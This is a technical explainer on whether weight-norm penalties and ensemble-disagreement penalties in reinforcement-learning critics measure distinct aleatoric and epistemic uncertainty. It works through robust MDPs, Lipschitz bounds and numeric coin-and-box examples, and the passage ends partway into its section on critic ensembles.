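# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in learned value functions: whether weight-norm and ensemble penalties overlap

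## Value functions and the two kinds of uncertainty in them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many agents estimate each action's long-run reward and prefer the actions with the highest estimates. The estimates contain errors, and the highest ones tend to be overestimates, so designers often have the agent subtract a penalty from each estimate before using it.

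Some designs subtract two penalties, one for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, the spread in outcomes that remains however much data the agent collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. In practice, the aleatoric penalty may be based on the size of the weights in the agent's neural network, and the epistemic penalty on disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that all estimate the same thing. Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control*, argue that these are two distinct penalties rather than the same penalty applied twice. Whether they really are distinct depends on what each penalty measures, and so first on what quantity a value estimate represents.

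### From rewards to critics

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′, drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on s and a, not on earlier history (the Markov property). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward one step ahead by γ, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent actually receives from some state and action onward:

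Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return Z is random, so the same action in the same state can lead to a different Z each time. The value function Q(s, a) is the expectation of Z, a single number for each state and action under a given policy.

The examples from here on use two actions. Each ends the task at once, so the return is just the payout. The coin action pays 0 or 20 depending on a fair coin flip, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times, receiving each payout 500 times. The steady action always pays 10, but the agent has tried it only once, so it cannot know that the payout never varies. Both actions have a value of 10.

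In a task with many steps the obvious way to estimate a value is to play the task out repeatedly and average the returns. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this estimator has very high variance, because each return adds up many random rewards, and that the agent must wait for the end of an episode before it can update anything. The usual alternative starts from the Bellman equation,

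Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

which holds because the return from here is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. After a single step the agent can therefore compute a Bellman target, y = r + γQ(s′, a′), and move its estimate of Q(s, a) some way towards it. In the version known as Q-learning, a′ is whichever action has the highest current estimate in s′.

The Bellman target includes an estimate of the next state's value, so any error in that estimate spreads back to earlier states. Murphy gives the example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. After one episode, the last state has a value of 1. After the second, the state before it has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the first state has a value of 0.81. Errors and penalties spread the same way. If an agent subtracts 1 from every Bellman target in a task that never ends,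 with γ = 0.99, its values end up lower by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called the critic estimates Q from a state and an action. Training adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared gap between its output and the target. If the target were computed with the same weights, each adjustment would also move the target. Agents therefore usually compute targets with a target network, an older copy of the critic that changes only slowly or at intervals. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this arrangement in DQN, a widely used Q-learning agent, and note that its critic outputs a single number without an uncertainty estimate. Such a critic would give both the coin action and the steady action a value of 10.

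### Spread in returns, spread in values

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both questions. A dictionary would settle what the word means, but no book would help predict the coin toss.

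For an agent, the same distinction separates two distributions that are easy to confuse because both describe how good an action might turn out to be. The return distribution describes the individual payouts. For the coin action, it has two spikes, at 0 and 20, with a standard deviation of 10, and more tries don't change it. The value distribution describes the agent's remaining uncertainty about the average payout. For the coin action after a thousand tries, it is a narrow hump around 10 with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

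*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) describes how to sample from the value distribution in a full Markov decision process. Each sample is the expected return under one set of transition probabilities, drawn according to how plausible that set is given the data. Taking the expectation averages out the environment's noise, so the samples differ only because the true transition probabilities are unknown, and this spread vanishes as data accumulate. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) calls the resulting random variable the epistemic value and notes that its uncertainty falls on average with more data, whereas the uncertainty of the return is by definition unaffected.

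An agent that explores using the distribution of returns instead of its beliefs about expected value can keep choosing worse actions. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a small proof of this. An agent with full information chooses between a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 and a sure payment of 1 − ε, with ε below one half. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws one sample for each action from the agent's beliefs about its value and takes the action with the higher sample. Since this agent has nothing left to learn, its beliefs are two fixed numbers, ½ and 1 − ε, and it takes the sure payment every time. If it mistakenly samples from the return distributions instead, the coin's sample is 1 half the time, which beats 1 − ε, and the agent takes the worse action. With ε = 0.1, it loses an average of 0.4 on half the steps, or about 200 over 1,000 steps, and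 the losses continue at the same rate. Schmitt and colleagues describe a similar failure in agents that add a margin for uncertainty to each estimate to encourage exploration. If the margin came from the spread of returns, the agent would keep going back to the noisiest action.

The swap also fails in the other direction. The coin action's value distribution has a narrow peak at 10, so a user who needs at least 5 couldn't tell from it that half the payouts are zero.

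### The law of total variance

A standard identity in probability puts the two spreads on one scale. Let m stand for a model, meaning one complete account of how the environment behaves, and let the agent hold a distribution over models given its data. Then

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | m)] + Var(E[Z | m]).

Total variance equals the mean of the within-model variances plus the variance of the model means. In a neural network, each setting of the weights counts as a model. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which the first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic.

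For the coin action, each model is a possible probability of getting 20. Suppose the agent initially treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 500 payouts of each kind, the mean of the within-model variances is 99.9 and the variance of the model means is 0.1.

Suppose the agent considers three models of the steady action. The first always gives a reward of 10. The second gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, for a mean of 5, and the third gives 10 or 20 with equal probability, for a mean of 15. The agent starts with equal weight on each model. A reward of 10 is certain under the first model and has probability ½ under the other two, so observing it once shifts the weights to ½, ¼ and ¼. The within-model variances are 0, 25 and 25, and their weighted average is 12.5. The model means are 10, 5 and 15, and their weighted variance is also 12.5.

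| Action | Estimated value | Mean of within-model variances | Variance of model means | Total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin, 1,000 tries | 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Steady, 1 try | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The agent's choice depends on which column it penalises. If it subtracts one standard deviation of the total, the coin action scores 0 and the steady action scores 5, so it picks the steady action. If it subtracts one standard deviation of the model means only, the scores are about 9.7 and 6.5, so it picks the coin action.

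The steady action has no noise, yet its aleatoric entry is 12.5. That entry averages the noise across the agent's candidate models, and one data point isn't enough to rule out the noisy ones. After ten payouts of 10 in a row, both entries drop to about 0.05. So the "aleatoric" column can also fall with more data, even though the quantity it estimates cannot. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) makes the corresponding objection to the version of the split that uses entropy instead of variance. It argues that the within-model average only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be badly off when data is finite.

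Noise also increases epistemic uncertainty, and this effect involves no estimation error. The variance of an average over n independent tries is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single payout. After 10 tries, the variance of the average payout is 10 for the coin action and 0.1 for an action whose payouts have a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of tries, the agent is therefore less certain about the noisier action's true average payout. *JUCAL* (2026), which covers calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, lists lower epistemic uncertainty as an expected indirect effect of less noise. A correct measure of epistemic uncertainty will respond to noise wherever data are limited, which complicates any claim that two penalties respond to entirely different things.

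### Reasons for pessimism

Nothing so far explains why an agent should subtract anything. If its estimates are right on average, why not use them as they are?

Learned value functions tend to overestimate, partly because taking the maximum over actions favors estimates that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5. With ten such actions, the average of the highest estimate is almost 11. The agent then uses this inflated value in a Bellman target, which spreads the error to the estimates for earlier states.

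Actor-critic agents have this problem in a sharper form. They train a separate network, the actor, to output actions that the critic rates highly, so the training itself amounts to a search for the critic's mistakes. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, bounds the damage. If the critic's estimates have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the overestimation introduced by one update is at most

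(γ / 2α̃) · E[max σ²(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over next actions, σ² is (roughly) the variance of the estimate, and α̃ is smaller the more fully the actor exploits the critic. Wider spread permits more overestimation, which is the case for a penalty that grows with spread.

Designers disagree about which spread to use. Özalp observes that current methods mostly use epistemic uncertainty, measured with ensembles, and considers this a mistake because unfamiliar actions are the ones an agent should try. His agent penalises the spread in one-step Bellman targets, which he classes as aleatoric. He uses the term loosely, since by his own account the spread includes variation that arises when the actor exploits small critic errors. This variation occurs even in deterministic environments and would be absent with a perfect critic.

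The other main reason for pessimism is that some agents cannot test their value estimates by acting. An agent that learns while acting will try an action it overrates, receive less than expected and revise the estimate. An offline agent learns from a fixed record and gets no such correction. If the record's only data on an action worth 5 is one lucky payout of 20, an unpenalised offline agent may choose that action indefinitely. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical offline remedy as penalising areas where the estimation error is likely to be large.

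Neither reason involves disliking risk. A hospital might prefer a treatment with steady results to one with the same average but much more variable results, even after ten thousand cases. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports agents built to have this kind of preference. In a simulated world with a high-variance puddle, they cut the variance of returns by 40 to 50 per cent compared with a plain actor-critic, at about the same mean return. A penalty for risk should always apply to the coin action, since its payouts will always vary, while a penalty for distrust of an estimate should be close to zero for the coin action after 1,000 tries and substantial for the steady action after one.

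To encourage exploration, an agent can add a bonus rather than a penalty where epistemic uncertainty is high, because it can learn the most from those actions. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) takes this approach and also lists practical difficulties in representing epistemic uncertainty about values with neural networks, propagating it from state to state and optimising against it.

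### What the agent can see, and which models it considers

Suppose now that the coin lands before the agent acts, and that a lamp lights up whenever it lands heads, the side that pays 20. An agent with no view of the lamp faces a variance of 100 forever. Give it a view of the lamp, and the coin action turns into two situations, one that always pays 20 and one that always pays 0. At first the agent does not know what the lamp signifies, so its uncertainty is still large, but a few tries will now remove it. The environment has not changed at all. (The best policy has: coin action when the lamp is lit, steady action when it is dark, for an average of 15 instead of 10.)

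Hüllermeier and Waegeman, following the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have a clear meaning only relative to a particular model of the problem. In their example, two classes of data points overlap but become separable once a second feature is available. They add that extra features generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data to fit. *JUCAL* points out that new features lower aleatoric uncertainty on average but can still raise it in a particular case. For example, a property that seems almost impossible to sell may have about even odds of selling once the buyer learns it is a penthouse on Park Avenue.

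The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model class. If the agent had considered only constant payouts for the steady action, one try would have revealed the payout, and both entries in that action's row would be zero. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* uses the same fixed noise level for every model in its experiments, so the aleatoric term is constant and any difference in variance between inputs counts as epistemic, whatever its cause. An agent whose aleatoric term is the same in every state cannot represent one state as noisier than another.

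Hidden variables can also produce an error that is neither aleatoric nor epistemic. Suppose the offline record comes from someone who could see the lamp and took the coin action only when it was lit. In that record, the coin action always gives a reward of 20. An agent that cannot see the lamp will find no noise in those rewards and, if the record is long enough, no shortage of data, so it will estimate the action's value at 20. The correct value for an agent that acts without seeing the lamp is 10, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

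Pace and colleagues call this delphic uncertainty and give it a third term in the law of total variance, which is the variance of the value across different "worlds" that fit the record equally well. Here, the coin action always gives a reward of 20 in one world, and the other world has the lamp. The values are 20 and 10, so with equal weight on each world the delphic term is 25. The aleatoric term is 50, the average of the variances within the two worlds. That variance is 0 in the world without a lamp and 100 in the world with one, where an agent that cannot see the lamp gets 0 or 20 with equal probability. Given a long enough record, the epistemic term is close to zero. To estimate the delphic term, they train several models of the world, each with its own account of the hidden variable, and measure how much their values differ. Critics that all lack the hidden variable would agree on 20.

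## How a penalty on network weights follows from robustness to model error

The agent that could not see the lamp overrated the coin action because its model of the environment was wrong. An agent can guard against a wrong model by considering a set of models and planning as if the worst of them were true. Under some conditions, this is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of the norm of the critic's weights. Zhang and Zheng base their aleatoric penalty on such results. The derivation is exact for one simple type of critic, but neural networks require several approximations, none of which involves noise in the environment.

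### Planning for the worst model

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, the collection of transition models against which the agent guards. The set usually contains every model within some distance δ, the radius, of a nominal model p°, which might be a simulator or an estimate from data. Researchers also tend to assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case at one state and action places no limits on the worst case at another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, write the robust Bellman operator as

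(TV)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ min E_q[V(s′)]],

where V(s) is the value of a state, the outer expectation is over the policy's actions, and the minimum runs over the next-state distributions q in the set for s and a. Without the minimum, this would be the ordinary Bellman equation.

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 20 with even odds under the nominal model, and the set allows the probability of 20 to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case is 0.4, so the robust target uses a next value of 8 instead of 10. Subtracting 2 from the nominal next value gives the same target. Finding the minimum can take a lot of computation when there are many states, while subtracting a number takes little, so there is a practical reason to look for sets whose worst case has a simple formula.

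This link between robustness and regularisation (adding a penalty to whatever a learner optimises) was studied in supervised learning before reinforcement learning. Derman and Mannor (2020, *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*) credit Xu and colleagues with being the first to interpret a regularised method, the support vector machine, as a robust one, in 2009. For reinforcement learning, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*) proved that penalising the policy is equivalent to guarding against errors in the reward function. Guarding against errors in the transition probabilities as well adds a penalty that depends on the value function.

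The form of that second penalty depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) gives two examples. If the transition probabilities can change by up to a fixed Euclidean distance, the penalty is proportional to the Euclidean norm of the vector of all state values. If the limit is on the sum of absolute changes, the penalty is proportional to the largest absolute state value. Neither penalty is a norm of network weights. A penalty on the weights follows only if the distance between models is defined in terms of the critic's features.

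### The exact result for a linear critic

A linear critic describes each state by a list of d numbers, the features ψ(s), and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of those features, V(s) = w·ψ(s). The first feature is always 1, so the first weight is a bias that shifts every value by the same amount.

An integral probability metric (IPM) between two distributions p and q is the largest difference between their expectations of any function in a chosen class. Zhou and colleagues choose the functions ξ·ψ(s) whose weights ξ have a norm of at most 1. The expectations of such a function under p and q differ by ξ·(m_q − m_p), where m_p and m_q are the average feature vectors of the next state under each distribution. With Euclidean norms, this difference is largest when ξ points along m_q − m_p, so the IPM is the distance between the two average feature vectors.

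The worst case follows almost at once. A linear critic's expected next value is w·m_q, so only the average feature vector matters. Within the uncertainty set, that vector can move up to δ away from its nominal position in any direction, except that its first coordinate must stay at 1. The most damaging move is directly against the remaining weights, w₂ to w_d. It lowers the expected value by δ times their length:

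min E_q[V(s′)] = E_p°[V(s′)] − δ‖w₂:d‖.

This is Zhou and colleagues' Proposition 1. For a critic with V = 7 + 3x + 4y, the non-bias weights have norm 5, so a radius of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.2 × 5 = 1.

The result requires that the features not be redundant, because otherwise the average could not move in every direction. The proof also allows q to contain negative "probabilities", provided that they sum to 1. Zhou and colleagues note that this makes no difference for small δ if the nominal model gives every next state some probability. Otherwise the formula can subtract too much. For example, if the nominal next state is certain and is already the worst state in the environment, no genuine distribution over next states could be worse, yet the formula still subtracts δ‖w₂:d‖. Zhou and colleagues ran the IPM version on deterministic simulated robots, where every next state but one has probability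 zero, so there the formula gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

The charge also does not depend on the state or the action. In a task that never ends, this has an odd consequence. If V solves the ordinary Bellman equation for some policy, then V − c solves the robust one, with

c = γδ‖w₂:d‖ / (1 − γ),

because the bias weight can absorb the whole shift and the other weights stay as they were. Every value drops by the same amount, and the ranking of actions stays exactly the same. An agent that improves its policy by comparing actions would end up with the same policy as an agent with no penalty. (Tasks that end are different. A longer route incurs the charge more often, so the penalty favours actions that finish the episode sooner.) For the penalty to steer an agent away from particular actions in a continuing task, the radius would have to vary between them.

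### From linear critics to deep ones

In a neural critic, the outputs of the last hidden layer act as features. If the earlier layers were fixed, Proposition 1 would justify penalizing the final layer's weights. Zhou and colleagues instead subtract a norm of all the network's parameters except the final bias. They say the linear formula guided this choice, but they do not prove a corresponding result for networks. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes the same step for agents that must obey safety constraints, again by analogy.

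The penalty seemed to help in practice. Zhou and colleagues tested PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, with and without it on simulated robots whose joints became stiffer or whose actuators became weaker after training. Returns fell more slowly with the penalty. They also trained a small wheeled robot to navigate without steering noise, then tested it with strong, lopsided noise. PPO reached the target in every run with the penalty and in none without it.

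It is less clear why the penalty helped. The paper suggests that regularising the parameters may have improved the network's training. But its printed algorithm computes the norm from the previous iteration's weights, as part of the target, so the penalty lowers the targets and no gradient passes through it to shrink the weights. The same formula would shrink the weights if it were added to the training loss instead.

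There is also a more general route to a weight penalty, which Zhang and Zheng follow. It starts from the Lipschitz constant of the critic, the greatest rate at which the critic's output can change as its input changes. If the IPM uses all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, it becomes the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The worst case then satisfies

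min E_q[V(s′)] ≥ E_p°[V(s′)] − δ·Lip(V).

This holds for any critic with a finite Lipschitz constant, but only as an inequality, which can be very loose. The Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole state space, so one steep place determines the penalty everywhere. Suppose the value is 20 on a plateau and drops to 0 over a slope 0.2 metres wide, and the nominal next state is on the plateau, 5 metres from the bottom of the slope. With a radius of 0.5, the worst-case model moves a tenth of the probability to the bottom and lowers the expected value by 2. The slope's steepness is 100, so the bound subtracts 0.5 × 100 = 50 from the value of 20.

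If the value function had a jump, the bound would be infinite, although the true worst case would still be modest. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves, as its main theorem, that any positive Wasserstein radius makes the optimal robust value locally Lipschitz under natural conditions on rewards and dynamics, even where the ordinary optimal value is not. Guarding against model error therefore produces a smoother value function, but a smoother critic doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has guarded against the right errors.

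The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is hard to compute, so the next step replaces it with an upper bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. This bound is also loose, because the network can reach it only if each layer stretches its input in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

The last step replaces the product with a sum over layers, and the inequality no longer holds. If three successive layers each have a single weight of 10, the network's slope is 1,000 but the sum is 30, so subtracting 30δ may not cover a loss that could reach 1,000δ. Keeping the sum small still limits the product, and therefore the Lipschitz constant, because L positive numbers that add up to S have a product of at most (S/L)^L. But the sum is neither a multiple of the worst-case loss nor an upper bound on it.

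The sum of the layers' norms can also differ between critics that compute the same function. Networks commonly use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by 0.1 and the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If both norms were 1, they become 0.1 and 10. Their product is still 1, but their sum, and so the penalty, grows about fivefold, from 2 to 10.1. If the norm is in the training loss, gradient descent is pushed towards balancing the layers, because equal norms give the smallest sum for a given product. This pressure is absent if the norm is only in the target.

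The choice of norm also changes the scale of the penalty. Zhang and Zheng sum the absolute values of all the weights in each layer, which takes less computation than finding spectral norms. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, whose weights are each 0.1 or -0.1 at random, this sum is about 410, while the spectral norm is about 1.6. A coefficient that suits one of these norms would be far off for the other.

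Does shrinking the weights at least make agents robust? Zhang, Wang and Boedecker tested this by adding a penalty on the critic's weights to the training loss and then changing the physical parameters of simulated bodies. They scored six methods by their average return over the range of changes, including an unpenalised agent, one with a penalty on absolute weights and one with a penalty on squared weights. Lower ranks are better:

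| Task | No penalty | Absolute weights | Squared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 4.5 | 5.75 | 3.75 |
| Two-legged walker, standing | 2.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 5.25 | 3.5 | 3 |

The penalties reduced robustness on the walker and improved it on the four-legged robot. On the cart-pole, the squared penalty helped against two of the four kinds of change and hurt against the other two. Zhang and colleagues' own regulariser had the best average rank on all three tasks. Its penalty varies from state to state because it depends on how sensitive the next state's value is to the parameters of a transition model, here a simple local one centred on the observed next state. On this evidence, weight penalties can improve robustness, but not reliably.

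### Noise in the next state

If a penalty accounts for randomness in the environment, it should be larger where there is more randomness. For example, one transition might always lead to a state with value 10, while another leads to a state with value 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both have an expected next value of 10. The IPM penalty is δ‖w₂:d‖ in both cases because the critic's weights are the same.

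Zhou and colleagues describe another penalty that passes this test. Their double-sampling method draws two next states from the simulator for the same state and action, and treats the worse one as more likely. The penalty is δ times the gap between their values. In their experiments δ was 1/6, which puts a weight of 2/3 on the worse state and 1/3 on the better one. If the next value is always 10, the gap is always 0. With the coin, the two draws differ by 20 half the time, so the average penalty is 10δ, or about 1.7. However, the agent needs a simulator that it can reset to the same state.

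A third option measures the distance between models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outcomes. By a standard duality, the worst expected value within a KL radius δ is the maximum over λ > 0 of

−λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ.

For a small radius the best λ is large, and the first term is then close to E[V] − Var(V)/(2λ). The maximum is at λ = √(Var(V)/(2δ)), where the whole expression comes to

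E[V] − √(2δ·Var(V)).

The penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the next value. For the coin with δ = 0.02, the formula gives a penalty of 2. This matches the direct calculation, since a KL radius of 0.02 around a fair coin allows the probability of a value of 20 to fall to about 0.4.

| Next value (even odds) | IPM charge | Double-sampling charge, on average | KL charge, approximately |
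| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10 | δ‖w₂:d‖ | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 11 | δ‖w₂:d‖ | δ | √(2δ) |
| 0 or 20 | δ‖w₂:d‖ | 10δ | 10√(2δ) |

(The δ in each column has its own units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

The columns differ because the worst-case models can put probability on different states. A model within a finite KL divergence of p° can only reweight the next states that p° already allows, so the penalty is zero when the next state is certain. The same is true of double sampling. An IPM or Wasserstein set can include models that lead to other states, so the penalty depends on how values vary across states, whether or not the transition is noisy. An R-contamination set allows the next state to be anything with probability R, so its penalty is R times the gap between the expected next value and the lowest value in the environment. If that lowest value is 0, the penalty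 is 10R for both the certain transition and the coin.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit this. They added small random disturbances to the robots' actuators before testing double sampling, because most uncertainty sets make sense only for noisy environments. They tested the IPM penalty without the disturbances, explaining that it also applies to deterministic transitions. They were using the penalty to protect against simulator error, which can occur without noise.

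More noise can even lower a penalty based on steepness. Suppose a gust of wind moves an agent a random distance of up to h metres left or right, with all distances equally likely, and the agent receives a reward of 20 if it ends up to the right of a line. The expected reward rises from 0 to 20 across a strip 2h wide, so its slope is 10/h. The slope is 10 with gusts of up to 1 metre and 2 with gusts of up to 5 metres. The stronger gusts make the reward uncertain over a strip five times as wide, but they reduce the Lipschitz penalty to a fifth.

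### What the radius stands for

Papers on robust Markov decision processes mostly treat the uncertainty set as a description of what the agent doesn't know. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, write that the set typically controls the confidence level of a model estimate. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, explicitly classify uncertainty about the model, which often results from limited or noisy data, as epistemic.

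If the radius represents ignorance, it should shrink as data accumulate, and Derman and Mannor give a schedule under which it does. Their set contains distributions over transition models, while the others here contain distributions over next states. They guarantee that, with high probability, the robust value doesn't overstate how well the policy will do on new models from the same source. The radius this requires shrinks toward zero roughly as n^(−1/m), where n is the number of observations and m is the number of states times the number of actions (for m above 2). With 10 states and 2 actions, halving the radius takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much data. Derman and Mannor also distinguish "internal" uncertainty, the randomness of the system, from "external" uncertainty about its parameters. They say that earlier regularisation methods in reinforcement learning dealt with the internal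 kind, and they offer their own regulariser for the external kind.

In Zhou and colleagues' work, the nominal model is a simulator and the true system is a physical robot. Measurements of the robot would reduce the mismatch between the two, though more simulated data would not. The radius therefore still represents something the designers could learn.

The penalty could arguably also be read as aleatoric. Suppose traffic on a bus route follows different probabilities from one day to the next, and nothing the agent observes in the morning predicts which. A designer could set the radius δ to cover this day-to-day variation. Because the variation is noise relative to what the agent can see, no amount of data would justify shrinking the radius. The formula for the penalty would be the same, but the reason for choosing δ would be different.

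This kind of double reading is possible quite generally. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, compares robust agents with risk-sensitive agents, which know the true model but dislike bad luck. He proves that for certain pairs of objectives the two kinds of agent have the same optimal actions in every state. One of his uncertainty sets allows any next-state distribution that gives no state more than 1/α times its nominal probability. In terms of rewards, a robust agent with α = 0.8 that faces the coin assumes that the probability of 0 is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and expects 7.5. The matching risk-sensitive agent trusts the fair coin but averages only over the worst 80 per cent of outcomes, which are the 50 per cent that give 0 and another 30 per cent that give 20. That average is also 6/0.8 = 7.5. Osogami proves a similar equivalence between exponential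 utility, a classic way to express dislike of risk, and a worst case over models in which each model is penalized for its KL divergence from the nominal one.

These equivalences have limits. Osogami works with a finite number of steps and applies his tail average at each step instead of once to the total. Hau and colleagues point out that the equivalence with robust Markov decision processes is known only for risk measures that are consistent from step to step, which excludes most of the popular ones when an agent applies them to the whole return. Conditional value at risk, the average over a worst fraction of outcomes, is among those excluded, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that it still has a robust interpretation as the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget.

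Hau and colleagues also show that one risk measure can cover both kinds of uncertainty without distinguishing between them. The entropic risk of a random return Z is −(1/a) log E[exp(−aZ)], where a larger a means more aversion to risk. Their agent applies this measure to the noise within each model and then to the uncertainty over models. If the unknown model can change at every step, the result equals the entropic risk under the average of all the candidate models.

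Suppose a fair coin pays 0 or 20, and a sealed box holds either 0 or 20, with even odds as far as the agent knows. The uncertainty about the coin is entirely noise, while the uncertainty about the box comes entirely from the agent's ignorance. Their average model is the same, so with a = 0.1 this agent values both at about 5.7, a penalty of 4.3 relative to the mean of 10. Looking inside the box once removes its penalty, but the coin's penalty is still 4.3 after a thousand flips.

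We can tell which kind of uncertainty a penalty covers by how it changes when the agent gets more data and when the environment gets noisier. We can't tell from the penalty's form, or from a proof that it is equivalent to some worst case.

### Weight norms under more data and more noise

For a linear critic, the response is easy to work out. Suppose the critic learns by least squares from n noisy returns, using d uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance 1, plus a bias. Each return has noise with standard deviation σ. Each fitted weight then has an error variance of about σ²/n. Errors in either direction add to the squared length of the weight vector on average, so

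E‖ŵ‖² ≈ ‖w‖² + dσ²/n,

where ŵ is the fitted vector and w the true one, leaving out the bias. With a true length of 3 and 50 features, the typical fitted length is:

| Noise σ | 100 returns | 10,000 returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.1 |

Noise in the returns raises the weight norm only while data are scarce. The extra term dσ²/n is also the variance of the critic's estimate, averaged over states (again leaving out the bias). This variance is epistemic by the usual definition, and a good ensemble is supposed to detect it. With plenty of data, the norm settles at 3, the steepness of the true value function, however noisy the returns are.

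Penalizing the weights during training can make a robustness penalty based on their norm grow with more data instead of shrinking. Adding λ times the squared weights to the squared error multiplies each fitted weight by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of returns. With λ = 100 and no noise, the norm of the fitted weights is 1.5 after 100 returns and 2.97 after 10,000. The robustness penalty would therefore roughly double, and it would be smallest where the agent knows least.

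A network large enough to fit every return exactly behaves differently again. Suppose the true value is 10 everywhere on a line one metre long, each return is 0 or 20, and the states in the data are evenly spaced. Wherever two neighbouring returns differ, the fitted function has to rise or fall by 20 within about 1/n metres, where n is the number of returns. Its steepest slope is therefore at least about 2,000 with 100 returns and 200,000 with 10,000, and the product of the layers' spectral norms has to be at least as large. In this case the norm grows with both the noise and the amount of data. If every return were 10, a flat function would fit them all. A real critic could resemble any of these cases, depending on its size, how long it trains on the same data and whether its loss penalises the weights.

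## What disagreement in an ensemble of critics measures

A weight-norm penalty with a fixed coefficient is the same for every action, but disagreement among critics can vary between actions, so penalizing it can steer an agent away from particular ones. Designers usually treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Özalp, for example, describes pairs of critics, larger ensembles and dropout (randomly switching off units in one network) as ways to estimate that uncertainty. How well disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty depends on what makes the critics differ and on the targets they learn from.

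### Building an ensemble and penalising its spread

The simplest ensemble is several copies of one network, trained on the same data from different random initial weights. *BCPPO* (2026), which trains agents under safety constraints, also gives each critic a bootstrap mask, a random selection of the training examples. Resampling simulates the other datasets the agent might have collected. Separate networks take a lot of memory, so *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) shares one large set of weights among all the critics and gives each critic only two vectors of its own per layer.

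For N critics, the mean and variance of the estimates are

Q̄(s, a) = (1/N) Σ Qᵢ(s, a)  and  σ²(s, a) = (1/N) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))².

A common target subtracts a multiple β of the standard deviation:

y = r + γ[Q̄(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′)].

An agent could subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation, but the variance is in squared units. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the standard deviation by ten and the variance by a hundred, so the variance penalty would need a new β.

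Many agents take the lowest estimate and never compute a spread:

y = r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, a′).

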